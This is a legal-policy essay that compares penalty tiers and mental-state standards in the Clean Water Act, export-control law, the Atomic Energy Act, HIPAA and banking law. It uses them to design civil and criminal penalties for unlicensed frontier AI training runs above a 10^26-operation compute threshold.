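That evening the crew had run a negative pressure test to check whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold. In this test, workers lower the pressure inside the well and watch for a rise, which may mean that oil or gas is leaking in. The pressure rose several times. According to facts Transocean admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cooperation Guilty Plea Agreement* (2013), BP's supervisors and the crew began monitoring a different pipe and saw no flow there. They treated the test as a success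 without finding out why the pressure on the first pipe was abnormal.

Anadarko had no part in these mistakes, but it owned a quarter of the well, and owners are liable even without fault. Section 1321 sets a separate civil penalty for oil spills, which a court can calculate by the barrel. Judge Carl Barbier could have imposed up to $1,100 a barrel, or about $3.5 billion, but in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015), he chose $50 a barrel, for a total of $159.5 million. He reasoned that severe penalties are for punishment and deterrence, and that there was little reason for either when the owner had done nothing wrong, but that a polluting business should still bear some of the cost of keeping water clean.

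The oil-spill penalty also has a higher maximum, at the time $4,300 a barrel, for gross negligence or willful misconduct. Barbier found BP grossly negligent in 2014, which almost quadrupled its potential civil penalty, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. At 3.19 million barrels, the new maximum was about $13.7 billion. BP settled the following year, and EPA's *Deepwater Horizon* puts the Clean Water Act part of the settlement at $5.5 billion.

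In the criminal cases, BP and Transocean pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor of negligent discharge. Transocean admitted only "ordinary negligence", meaning that its crew fell below the industry's standard of care. It paid a $100 million fine and another $300 million for restoration and research. BP admitted worse conduct. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, BP's two supervisors on the rig saw clear signs that oil and gas were entering the well and chose not to take obvious steps to prevent a blowout. That sounds more like recklessness than carelessness, but the Act doesn't make recklessness a separate crime.

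BP was fined $1.15 billion for the misdemeanor. The Clean Water Act's maximum of $25,000 a day would have come to $2,175,000 over 87 days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013). Prosecutors reached the larger figure through the general rule that allows fines of up to twice the financial loss, but they were not sure of winning that point in court. BP could have argued that calculating the loss would complicate sentencing too much, or that a jury had to find the amount beyond a reasonable doubt. If BP had won, the maximum total fine for all its crimes would have been $8.19 million.

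BP also pleaded guilty to eleven felony counts of seaman's manslaughter, which requires only negligence, and to obstructing Congress by understating the flow of oil. The plea did not apply the twice-the-loss rule to those counts. BP was fined $500,000 for each death, or $5.5 million in all, and $100 million for a misdemeanor count of killing migratory birds. These amounts have very little to do with degrees of blame. The twice-the-loss rule doubles financial loss, which courts have read to exclude pain and suffering.

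Penalties within a single tier can vary widely. According to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General, an offshore platform worker named Shumaker pleaded guilty in 2020 under the same negligence provision as BP. He received a year of probation and a $2,500 fine, the statutory minimum for one day. BP's fine was 460,000 times as large. The company representative in charge of the platform, who had failed to report the discharge, received two years' probation and a $10,000 fine.

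Prosecutors had much less success against individuals over the Deepwater Horizon spill. They charged BP's two rig supervisors, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, with manslaughter, but only the pollution misdemeanor remained by the time of trial. Kaluza was acquitted in February 2016, even though BP had already admitted that he was negligent. Vidrine pleaded guilty and received ten months' probation, the Associated Press (2016) reported. David Rainey, the executive through whom BP had admitted obstructing Congress, was also acquitted. He was the highest-ranking BP executive to face charges, according to Insurance Journal (2016), and his case concerned the spill estimates rather than the spill itself.

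### Discharge permits and training licenses

A training license would resemble a discharge permit in two ways. Acting without permission would be an offense even if no harm followed, and the regulator would depend heavily on figures the company itself produced.

The Clean Water Act's self-measurement rules are probably the part most worth copying. An AI law could require anyone who operates a large enough cluster of chips to measure and record the computing power each training run uses. Failing to do so would then be an offense in itself, and missing logs would be evidence of it. Prosecutors would not have to reconstruct utilization figures to prove that the run crossed the threshold. Editing the logs to hide a run would be a felony even if the true total was below 10^26 operations.

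Checking the figures would be harder for AI training than for water pollution. An inspector can take a sample from a factory's outflow, and anybody can see a film of oil on the water, which is one of the legal tests for a harmful spill. A training run leaves no such trace, so an inspector who arrived afterward would have to work from chip logs, electricity records and invoices, most of which the developer would hold.

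Innocent mistakes would also look different in frontier training. A factory may discharge waste every day for years through equipment that wears out, so even a careful operator will occasionally exceed a limit. The Act makes some allowance for this by counting a single "operational upset" that breaks several limits at once as one violation. A frontier developer carries out only a few large runs and plans each one for months. It has to estimate the total compute anyway, because that largely determines the cost of the run.

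A developer can therefore make an honest mistake about the total only if it planned a run fairly close to the threshold. The careful developer estimated 35% utilization, and the run would reach the threshold at 38.6%, so the gap was small enough for a software fault to matter. With 100,000 chips instead of 20,000, the same run would reach the threshold at 7.7% utilization, and no competent team would plan for a cluster to perform that badly. A strict judge might ask why the careful developer did not apply for a license as a precaution, since its estimate was only 9% below the threshold. For large developers, confusion about the counting rules, such as whether later fine-tuning is part of the same run, seems a more likely excuse than bad arithmetic.

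A training run is also much easier to stop than an oil spill. BP knew within days that oil was entering the Gulf, and the flow continued for almost three months. Prosecutors still charged the whole discharge as negligent, presumably because BP was trying to stop it and could not. A developer that discovers it has crossed the threshold can save the model and halt the run almost at once, so a licensing law could reasonably treat every operation after the discovery as part of a more serious offense.

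Daily fines suit pollution better than AI training. On the narrowest reading, the hypothetical run is illegal for only six days, so the Clean Water Act's daily maximum would allow a fine of $150,000 for negligence, or $200,000 under general sentencing law. The run takes 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at an assumed $2 each. The rule that led to BP's large fine might not help, because an unlicensed run might cause no one a financial loss, and the developer's gain is hard to value before it sells anything. An AI law would need its own basis for large fines, such as the cost of the run.

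The Act's tiers would separate the first three of the five hypothetical developers well. The careful developer would owe a civil penalty, the careless one would be guilty of a misdemeanor, and the knowing one would face up to three years in prison. The endangering developer would face fifteen years only if the danger was imminent, which would be hard to prove for a model that nobody had used outside the company. The concealing developer, who knew the license rule and hid the run, would face the same three years as the developer who had never heard of the rule. Prosecutors could add the false-records felony if the concealing developer had falsified a required document or tampered with its monitoring, but a company that kept quiet and filed nothing might have done neither.

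## Export-control and atomic energy law: penalties built around willfulness

Export-control law and the Atomic Energy Act, unlike the Clean Water Act, distinguish people who defy a rule they know about from people who have never heard of it. Both laws reserve prison almost entirely for willful violations, so someone who defies the rule could go to prison for a decade or more, while someone unaware of it would usually pay a civil penalty.

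### Two tiers for exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and issues licenses. Exporters violate the Act if they ship without a required license, break a license's conditions, or fail to keep required records.

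The Act's lower tier, set out in the US Code's *Penalties*, is a civil penalty of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The clause mentions no mental state, and in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993) a federal appeals court held that an earlier export law with a similar clause allowed civil penalties without proof of fault. Inflation adjustments had raised the $300,000 figure to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*, and it stayed there because the White House cancelled the 2026 adjustments.

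The upper tier is a felony for anyone who "willfully" commits a violation, with a fine of up to $1,000,000 and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Act has no misdemeanor. Willfulness usually means knowing that the conduct is unlawful, so a trader who knowingly sends a restricted chip to China but has never heard of export licenses commits no crime under the Act.

Civil penalties can still be very large, even though they don't require proof of what a company's managers knew. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. That was twice the value of the equipment, which was the most BIS could impose.

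Besides fining a company, BIS can revoke its licenses or forbid it to export controlled items, again without a conviction. After a conviction, the company or person also forfeits the proceeds of the crime, and BIS can bar them from exporting for up to ten years. An export ban may hurt a business that depends on foreign sales more than any fine would.

Under export-control law, anyone who makes a statement to the Commerce Department about a license must correct it immediately after receiving information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed. This is a negligence standard, although the law has no crime of negligence. An AI licensing law could impose the same duty. Suppose the careful developer had told the agency that its run would stay under 10^26 operations because it expected 35% utilization. Once its logs showed that utilization was heading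 for 40%, it would have to correct the statement, whether or not anyone at the company had calculated the new total.

### The knowing tier that disappeared

Export law used to separate knowing from willful violations. The Export Administration Act of 1979, in the version printed in the US Code's *Violations* (2015), punished a knowing violation with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000 or five times the value of the exports, whichever was greater. A person who violated the Act willfully, and knew that the goods were going to a "controlled country", such as a communist state, or to one under foreign-policy controls, faced up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Companies faced fines of up to $1,000,000 or five times the value of the exports for the same offense.

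The upper tier therefore required an exporter to know both that the shipment was illegal and where it was going. An exporter who knew a shipment was illegal but believed it was going to Canada belonged in the lower tier, as did one who knew the goods were going to Moscow but had never heard of export licenses.

The tiers never matched mental states very neatly. In 1985, Congress made it a crime to possess goods with "reason to believe" that someone would export them illegally. If the export would have violated national security controls, the possessor faced the upper tier's ten-year penalty, even though the required mental state was close to negligence.

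Poor results do not seem to be why Congress abolished the knowing tier. The 1979 Act was temporary and lapsed for the last time in 2001. During lapses, presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That statute also supplied the penalties, according to *Penalties*, an archived government page from the period.

The emergency statute made only willful violations a crime. After Congress raised its penalties in 2006 and 2007, the statute allowed up to 20 years in prison and a $1,000,000 fine, or a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Stanford University's *Export Controls*, a compliance guide, lists these figures, which are almost the same as those in the 2018 Act. Prosecutors had worked without the knowing tier for 17 years by the time Congress wrote a permanent law, and the drafters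 apparently copied the penalties already in use.

This history is weak evidence that a licensing law can do without a separate tier for knowing violations. Export enforcement has functioned without one for 25 years, but the maximum prison term doubled over the same period, so the law now covers fewer people and punishes them more harshly.

### Fault inside the civil tier

The 2018 Act lets the Commerce Department set civil penalty levels according to the seriousness of the violation and the violator's culpability and cooperation. The department's published penalty guidelines, last substantially revised in September 2024, sort cases by whether the violation was "egregious" and whether the company reported it voluntarily.

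Take an unlicensed sale worth $10 million, for which the statutory maximum is $20 million. The guidelines give these starting points, which officials then adjust:

| | Company reported it | Company did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

In deciding whether a case is egregious, officials give the most weight to willfulness or recklessness, awareness of the conduct, and harm to the purposes of the controls. They look at whether managers were involved, whether anyone tried to hide the violation, and whether it was part of a pattern. A reckless exporter can therefore face a starting penalty twice that of a careless one, although the statute doesn't mention recklessness or carelessness.

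The guidelines also count it as a mitigating factor if BIS would probably have granted a license had the company applied. That would be a sensible rule for AI training. A developer that miscounted its training operations but had good security and a well-tested safety plan has done much less damage to a licensing system than one the agency would have turned down.

Grading fault this way is easier because officials need no jury and no proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but it is also less secure for both sides. The department that investigates the company also decides whether its conduct was egregious, and although the Act guarantees a formal hearing, companies usually settle before one. The department can also rewrite its guidelines without Congress, which it could not do if the tiers were set by statute.

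### What counts as knowledge

Many export rules apply only to someone who has "knowledge" of a particular fact, such as what a customer will do with a chip. The regulations define knowledge of a fact to include both actual knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts.

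Unlike the Model Penal Code's test, the export definition makes no exception for a person who actually believes the fact is untrue. It also treats "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, which brings it closer to a negligence standard. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as a buyer who won't say what a product is for, and tells exporters not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering information.

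A definition this broad is easier to accept because prison still requires willfulness. Under these rules, knowledge creates a duty to get a license, and ignoring that duty brings a civil penalty. If a training law attached this definition directly to a felony, a developer whose engineers put the chance of crossing the threshold at 60% could face prison on a disputed reading of "high probability", even if its managers honestly expected to stay below the threshold.

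### Export rules that reach AI training

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on chips used to train AI models. It warned that a company may need a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if the company knows that the provider will train a model for a customer based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who help with such training may also need a license, even if no chip crosses a border. This is about as close as current American law comes to licensing a training run, but the requirement depends on the customer and the model's use, regardless of the run's size.

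Ordinary commercial training was still outside the rules. BIS had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent them in, for example, Malaysia. BIS (2026) announced a new rule in November to stop companies from evading the controls through data centers in third countries.

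The BIS interim final rule on remote GPU access took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

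A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If the invented developer's chips do 16-bit arithmetic, each one has a TPP of about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The developer has 20,000 chips. At 40% utilization, 750 of them would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the export rule applies at a far smaller scale than a frontier training license would.

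The two thresholds also measure different things, which matters for proving a mental state. The export threshold measures capacity, which anyone can work out from an inventory of chips, so a company can hardly claim that it owned 20,000 chips by mistake. A training threshold measures the total work done, which depends on utilization and is unknown until late in the run. A licensing law could therefore require operators to register any cluster above a certain capacity, well before a training run approaches 10^26 operations.

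The November rule also covers changes of use. An operator that bought its chips for a permitted purpose and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a license for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The change of policy shows one good reason to require willfulness. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access deployments are contestable. Companies that rented out chips in 2024 could point to fifteen years of official advice that cloud computing was not an export. They might owe civil penalties, but it would be very hard to prove that they knew they were breaking the law, and hard to see why they should go to prison. The counting rules for AI training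 will probably change at least as often as export policy.

### Chip cases

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip design tools, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold the tools to the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The Commerce Department had restricted exports to the university in 2015 because officials believed its supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

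Employees in China had dealt with the university as the "Central South CAD Center", and one told colleagues to write its real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. Using a false name is strong evidence of willfulness, because people rarely disguise a customer they believe they may lawfully serve. The company was held responsible for what its employees knew, as corporate criminal law allows.

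Several AI chip cases are still open. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley on three counts of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In a case involving the server maker Super Micro, a broker has pleaded guilty while a co-founder of the company denies the charges, as Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports.

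Goods that cross a border need paperwork, so a smuggler usually has to lie about the contents, the buyer or the destination, and the lie helps prosecutors prove that the smuggler knew the export was illegal. Training prosecutions would lack this advantage, because a developer can train a model on its own chips without telling anyone. Prosecutors may then be able to show that the developer trained the model without a license, but have no false documents to help prove that it knew this was illegal. Registration would help here too, because a developer that wanted to hide its training would have to file a false form or fail to file one.

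### Nuclear facilities without a license

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the usual model for people who want AI licensing, because it forbids anyone to build, possess or use a nuclear reactor without a license (42 U.S.C. § 2131). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors.

Sections 2272 and 2273 both raise the maximum sentence for the same act if the violator intended to injure the United States or to "secure an advantage to any foreign nation". Under section 2272, that intent raises the maximum for a willful violation of the ban from ten years in prison to life. Under section 2273, which covers lesser offenses such as willfully breaking many of the NRC's safety regulations, it raises the maximum from two years to twenty.

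The statutory fines are small, at $10,000 for operating without a license and $20,000 with a hostile purpose, though general federal sentencing law allows more. The civil penalty in section 2282 applies whatever the violator's state of mind and, adjusted for inflation, was about $372,000 a day in 2025.

Section 2273 also makes it a crime for a director, officer or employee of a company that builds reactors or supplies their parts to "knowingly and willfully" break the rules, if the violation impaired a basic safety component or could have done so if undetected. The penalty is up to two years in prison. Congress thus made potential danger an element of the crime without requiring proof that the person knew about it.

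Very few people have ever been in a position to run an unlicensed reactor, so the best example of section 2272 in use is a case about sharing nuclear expertise. Allen Ho, an engineer, recruited American experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without the authorization the Act requires. In 2016, prosecutors charged him with conspiring to do so with intent to secure an advantage to China, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. He pleaded guilty the following year to conspiracy without that intent, which carries a maximum of ten years, and a judge sentenced him to two years.

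The case suggests that a hostile-purpose tier may matter more in plea negotiations than at trial, because a defendant facing a life sentence has a strong reason to admit the lesser crime. That helps prosecutors, but it is also a reason to draft the aggravating fact narrowly. The phrase "any foreign nation" is broad enough to include allies. A developer that trained a model for the British health service without a license would arguably have intended to secure an advantage to a foreign nation.

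The 1979 export law offers a better pattern for AI. It based its higher penalty on the exporter's knowledge of where the goods were going. Prosecutors can prove that knowledge from contracts and shipping records, whereas proving purpose requires them to show why the defendant acted. An AI law could raise the maximum penalty for a developer who knew it was training a model for a hostile government's military or intelligence services. That wording would miss a developer who wanted to attack the country on its own behalf, so the law would need a separate clause for intent to injure.

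### Careless disregard

Most nuclear enforcement involves licensed operators who break a safety rule, and criminal charges are rare. The NRC's Enforcement Policy has long sorted violations into four severity levels. Levels I, II and III cover violations that caused, or could have caused, serious, significant and moderate safety or security consequences, respectively. Level IV covers violations that are less serious but more than minor. The base fine is the full amount for that type of licensee at Level I, 80% of that amount at Level II and 50% at Level III. A Level IV violation normally brings only a written notice.

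The NRC sets severity levels mainly by a violation's consequences, but it can raise the level if the violation was willful. A technician who forgets a fire inspection might commit a Level IV violation. If the technician deliberately skipped the inspection and signed the log anyway, the NRC could raise the violation to Level III. For power reactors, the agency normally uses a separate system that rates violations by their safety significance, but it assigns willful ones a severity level so that it can consider intent.

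The NRC defines "willful" more broadly than criminal courts usually do. Its definition covers both deliberate violations and "careless disregard", which is a form of recklessness despite its name. A person shows careless disregard by going ahead without finding out whether a requirement exists, what it means or whether it applies to them, while knowing that they may be breaking it.

This describes one likely kind of AI violation well. A developer might finish initial training at 0.91 × 10^26 operations and want to fine-tune the model for another month. Its lawyers are not sure whether fine-tuning counts toward the threshold, but nobody asks the agency because asking could cause a delay. The developer doesn't know that it is breaking the law, so a felony for willful violations might not reach it, but it has hardly made an innocent mistake. Under the NRC's approach, it would pay a higher civil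 penalty and nobody would go to prison.

The NRC requires stronger proof when it punishes individuals. Its rule on deliberate misconduct, which it uses to ban people from nuclear work, requires actual knowledge that the act would cause a violation, so careless disregard is not enough.

That difference decided the case of David Geisen, an engineering manager at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC's staff banned Geisen from the industry for five years, alleging that he had knowingly misled the agency about earlier inspections. A federal jury convicted him in 2007 of concealment and false statements, after the judge told jurors they could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In 2009 an NRC hearing board lifted the ban because the staff had not proved that he actually knew the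 statements were false.

A jury found against Geisen under the highest standard of proof, even though a board found for him under a much lower one. The two decisions are compatible because the jury could convict on deliberate ignorance, while the board had to find actual knowledge. The definition of knowledge can matter more than the burden of proof, and a licensing law that lets each tribunal define knowledge for itself risks the same result.

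### Which design suits a few expert developers

The table applies the three designs to the five versions of the hypothetical run, as if each law covered unlicensed training.

| Developer | Clean Water Act | Export controls | Atomic Energy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Civil penalty | Civil penalty | Civil penalty |
| Careless | Misdemeanor | Civil penalty, higher if reckless | Civil penalty, higher for careless disregard |
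| Knowing, but unaware of the license rule | Felony, up to 3 years | Civil penalty, perhaps at the egregious rate | Civil penalty |
| Concealing | Felony, up to 3 years | Felony, up to 20 years | Felony, up to 10 years, or life with a hostile purpose |
| Endangering | Felony, up to 15 years if the danger was imminent | Felony only if it knew the run was unlawful | Felony only if it knew the run was unlawful |

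The willfulness designs handle the concealing developer better and the endangering one worse. Under either design, a company could know from its own tests that its model might kill people, and its managers would still avoid prison if they had never heard of the license rule. That result is hard to defend but unlikely, because anyone who tests a frontier model for lethal capabilities probably knows something about AI law.

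A developer who knows the facts but not the rule would be less of a problem in practice than in theory. Probably a few dozen companies at most can afford a run of 10^26 operations, and they have lawyers. The government can also remove the excuse by writing to them, as BIS already does in export cases. BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by informing it, and in August 2022 it told the chip designer Nvidia by letter that the company would need a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. An unlicensed sale after such a letter is almost certainly willful. An AI agency could send the threshold and the counting rules to every operator of a large cluster at little cost.

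But expertise also helps defendants. Under a willfulness requirement, a company can pay for a legal opinion that its training run is exempt and later use the opinion as evidence that it believed it was acting lawfully. The opinion would be no defense to the felony under a knowledge requirement, because the company knew its total training compute and knew it had no license. This is the best argument for a knowing tier, and it gets stronger as licensees become more sophisticated. Clear counting rules and an agency that answers questions quickly would weaken the argument, because a company that chose a private opinion over a free official answer would appear to be avoiding the truth.

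Nuclear law is a less useful guide to penalizing carelessness, because nobody builds a reactor by accident and Congress had little reason to make doing so negligently a misdemeanor. A developer that plans a training run close to the compute threshold can cross it by accident. Under either willfulness design, that developer would face only civil penalties, which are probably enough for the company if they scale with the size of the run. At the $144 million cost assumed earlier, a maximum penalty of twice the run's cost would be $288 million.

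A fine on the company does much less to deter an executive who suspected that the run would exceed the licensing threshold and told the engineers to carry on. That executive is reckless, may never have known the true total, and under either design would face no criminal charge for the unlicensed run. The NRC's careless-disregard standard would raise the company's fine, but its rule for banning individuals would not cover the executive. A licensing law built around willfulness would need to add a misdemeanor, a personal fine or a ban from managing frontier training runs for such people.

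## Civil penalties without proof of fault

The Clean Water Act, export-control law and the Atomic Energy Act all have a civil penalty that applies regardless of what the violator knew. An AI licensing law would probably have one too. It would be the only penalty for a careful developer whose monitoring software undercounted its training compute, so most of the argument about its fairness concerns such companies.

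### What the agency would have to prove

Suppose a licensing agency learns of the hypothetical training run after it ends. To fine the developer, the agency must show that the developer ran the computation, used more than 10^26 operations, and had no license. The agency can prove the last point from its own files. It needs to show only that each fact is more likely than not.

The agency does not have to prove that the developer knew the total, had heard of the licensing rule or was careless. The penalty applies whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous.

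Most of the factual dispute would be about utilization, since invoices and electricity bills show roughly how many chips ran and for how long. To help the agency, Congress could have the law presume 50% utilization when a developer kept no usable logs, unless the developer proved a lower figure. That would put the hypothetical run at about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Courts generally accept reasonable presumptions in civil cases, but in criminal cases the Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element.

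A developer that honestly misread the counting rules, for example on fine-tuning, would be as liable as one that miscounted.

### Setting the amount

The Clean Water Act's penalty factors, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§1319 Enforcement*, cover more than blame. EPA and judges must both consider the "economic benefit" of the violation. EPA must also consider the violator's ability to pay, and judges must consider the penalty's economic impact on the violator. Only EPA's list includes culpability, but judges can consider it under a catch-all for "such other matters as justice may require".

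Economic benefit is the money a violator saved or made by breaking the law. EPA's standard calculation separates costs that the violator avoided altogether from costs that it only delayed. If a factory should have built a $10 million treatment plant but waited two years, and money earns 8% a year, the delay was worth:

$10,000,000 × (1.08² − 1) ≈ $1.66 million

This ignores taxes and inflation. The factory would also have avoided two years of operating costs.

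An unlicensed developer avoids the application fee and the cost of any testing or security that the license would have required, but the largest benefit is probably time. A company that skips a six-month review may release its model six months before a competitor that waited, and there is no good formula for valuing that lead. The benefit also depends on whether the agency would have approved the run, since a developer that would have been refused gained the whole model and not just a head start.

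Recovering the benefit is the easiest part of a no-fault penalty to defend, because even a blameless company has no good claim to money it made by breaking the rule. But recovery alone won't deter deliberate violators. If the agency catches one unlicensed run in four, a fine equal to the benefit still leaves violators well ahead on average, and the fine would have to be at least four times the benefit to make violations unprofitable. That multiplier makes little sense for a careful developer, which wasn't counting on escaping detection. A sensible schedule would recover the benefit from every violator and apply the multiplier only to those at fault.

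### The case for leaving fault out

To prove negligence, an agency has to show what a reasonable team would have done and what this team did instead. Nearly all the evidence is in the developer's forecasts, logs and internal messages, so missing records help the developer if the agency must prove fault to impose a fine. When fault only affects the size of the fine, a developer that was careful has a strong reason to produce its records, because they will lower it.

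The developer is also the only party that can reduce the risk of a mistake. It can install better monitoring, stop the run early or apply for a license it may not need. A penalty that applies regardless of fault gives it a reason to choose the cheapest of these, and no court has to decide afterward how much monitoring was reasonable.

A wrongly imposed civil penalty costs the company money but sends nobody to prison, so the law allows a lower standard of proof. Most civil fines in current AI laws and bills already apply regardless of the developer's state of mind.

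### The case against

The careful developer had its 35% forecast checked, but the actual figure was 40%. It is hard to say what it should have done differently, apart from leaving a bigger margin. To allow for an error of that size, it would have had to plan for no more than 0.875 × 10^26 operations. Strict liability therefore lowers the threshold by about an eighth for any developer with similar uncertainty. Congress might accept that reduction, but it should recognize the effect when deciding whether to impose strict liability.

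This burden would fall mostly on smaller developers. The largest laboratories plan runs far above the threshold and would apply for licenses anyway, so the companies that stop just short of it will tend to have less money and fewer lawyers. A fixed fine is also a larger share of their budgets. The Clean Water Act's ability-to-pay factor would help, but a rich company could exploit it by training through a subsidiary with no assets, so an AI law should measure ability to pay by the resources of whoever paid for the run.

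A penalty also carries stigma, even without a finding of fault. Customers and investors may read a headline that a company "illegally trained" a powerful model and not ask whether the agency found fault. Congress could reduce the damage by requiring the agency to state this in its order.

As a compromise, Canadian law lets defendants charged with most regulatory offenses escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable care. Canada's Supreme Court established this rule in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), a pollution case. The careful developer would probably succeed with that defense, but would also keep whatever it gained from the unlicensed run. Reducing the fine to the amount of that gain seems better than waiving it.

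### Fault as a measure of the fine

American health-privacy and banking laws already use the violator's mental state to set the size of civil penalties. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical records. Until 2009, a company that did not know of a HIPAA violation, and could not reasonably have known, had a complete defense to a civil penalty. Congress then replaced that defense with the lowest of four penalty tiers. Haynes Boone's *Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for Violations of HIPAA* (2024) describes this tier as covering violators who would not have known even by "exercising reasonable diligence".

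The next tier, "reasonable cause", covers violations that the company knew or should have known about but that fall short of willful neglect. Willful neglect means a conscious failure to comply or reckless indifference to the duty. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) raised the department's penalties to their 2025 levels in January, and HIPAA Journal lists the HIPAA amounts.

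Bank regulators set penalties in three tiers, based on both mental state and consequences. The amounts come from the *Notice of Inflation Adjustments for Civil Money Penalties* (2025), issued by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks.

| Law | Who falls in the tier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Did not know and could not reasonably have known | $145 to $73,011 per violation |
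| HIPAA | Reasonable cause | $1,461 to $73,011 per violation |
| HIPAA | Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 per violation |
| HIPAA | Willful neglect, not corrected | $73,011 to $2,190,294 per violation |
| Banking | Any violation of a banking law | Up to $12,567 a day |
| Banking | A violation, or a reckless unsafe practice, that forms a pattern, causes more than minimal loss or brings a gain | Up to $62,829 a day |
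| Banking | A knowing violation that knowingly or recklessly causes a substantial loss or gain | Up to $2,513,215 a day, or 1% of a bank's assets if that is less |

HIPAA's tiers differ mainly in their minimum penalties. The maximum per violation is the same for the first three tiers, so by the statute's terms an official could fine a blameless hospital as much as one that had neglected its duties and then fixed the problem. In 2019 the department announced lower annual caps for those three tiers, which reduces the problem only as long as the department keeps applying them. The banking law varies the maximums, and its highest is 200 times its lowest. This approach is better for AI because a low maximum protects a blameless developer even from a hostile agency.

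HIPAA's 30-day correction period is worth copying, with changes. A hospital generally owes no penalty if it corrects a violation within 30 days and was not guilty of willful neglect. A developer can't untrain a model, but it could stop the run, secure the model, report the mistake and apply for a license. If the developer did all four promptly, an AI law could limit the fine to the economic benefit the developer gained from the violation.

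The banking tiers also apply to individual officers and directors, who can owe the fines personally without any criminal conviction.

### Who may impose the fine

Until recently, Congress could have let a new AI agency decide these cases itself with little legal risk. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its in-house judges. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in "Suits at common law", the kind that English and early American law courts heard. The Court reasoned that civil penalties are meant to punish, which was the role of those courts, and that the SEC's claim closely resembled a common-law fraud suit.

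An exception covers "public rights", matters that Congress may assign to an agency without a jury. The Court left in place its 1977 decision in *Atlas Roofing*, which applied the exception to workplace safety rules resembling "a detailed building code".

A compute threshold looks more like a building code than a ban on fraud, because it is a numerical limit with no common-law counterpart and a developer can violate it without hurting anyone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), the Third Circuit has let the Federal Aviation Administration fine a company in-house under technical rules on shipping hazardous materials by air. The Fourth Circuit allowed in-house fines on nursing homes, partly because the rules applied even where no resident had been harmed. An AI agency's in-house fines for violating a compute threshold would have a good chance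 of being upheld in either court.

An agency would have a weaker case for imposing in-house fines for unlicensed AI training in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, where companies have built some of the largest AI data centers. That court asks whether Congress and the executive have historically controlled the subject without the courts. In *Texas Tobacco Barn*, it rejected in-house fines on a shop that sold flavored vapes without federal authorization, comparing the case to old lawsuits over bad food and wine. The case closely resembles AI licensing, since the shop's offense was to act without the government's permission. The same court upheld in-house penalties for bank officers because federal control of banks has a long history, which federal control of AI lacks.

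The Fifth Circuit has also extended *Jarkesy* beyond fines. In a March 2026 case about misleading advertisements by the software company Intuit, it held that the Federal Trade Commission could not decide in-house whether to order Intuit to stop running them. Misleading advertising resembles fraud much more than exceeding a compute limit does, but a developer ordered to halt a training run would surely cite the case.

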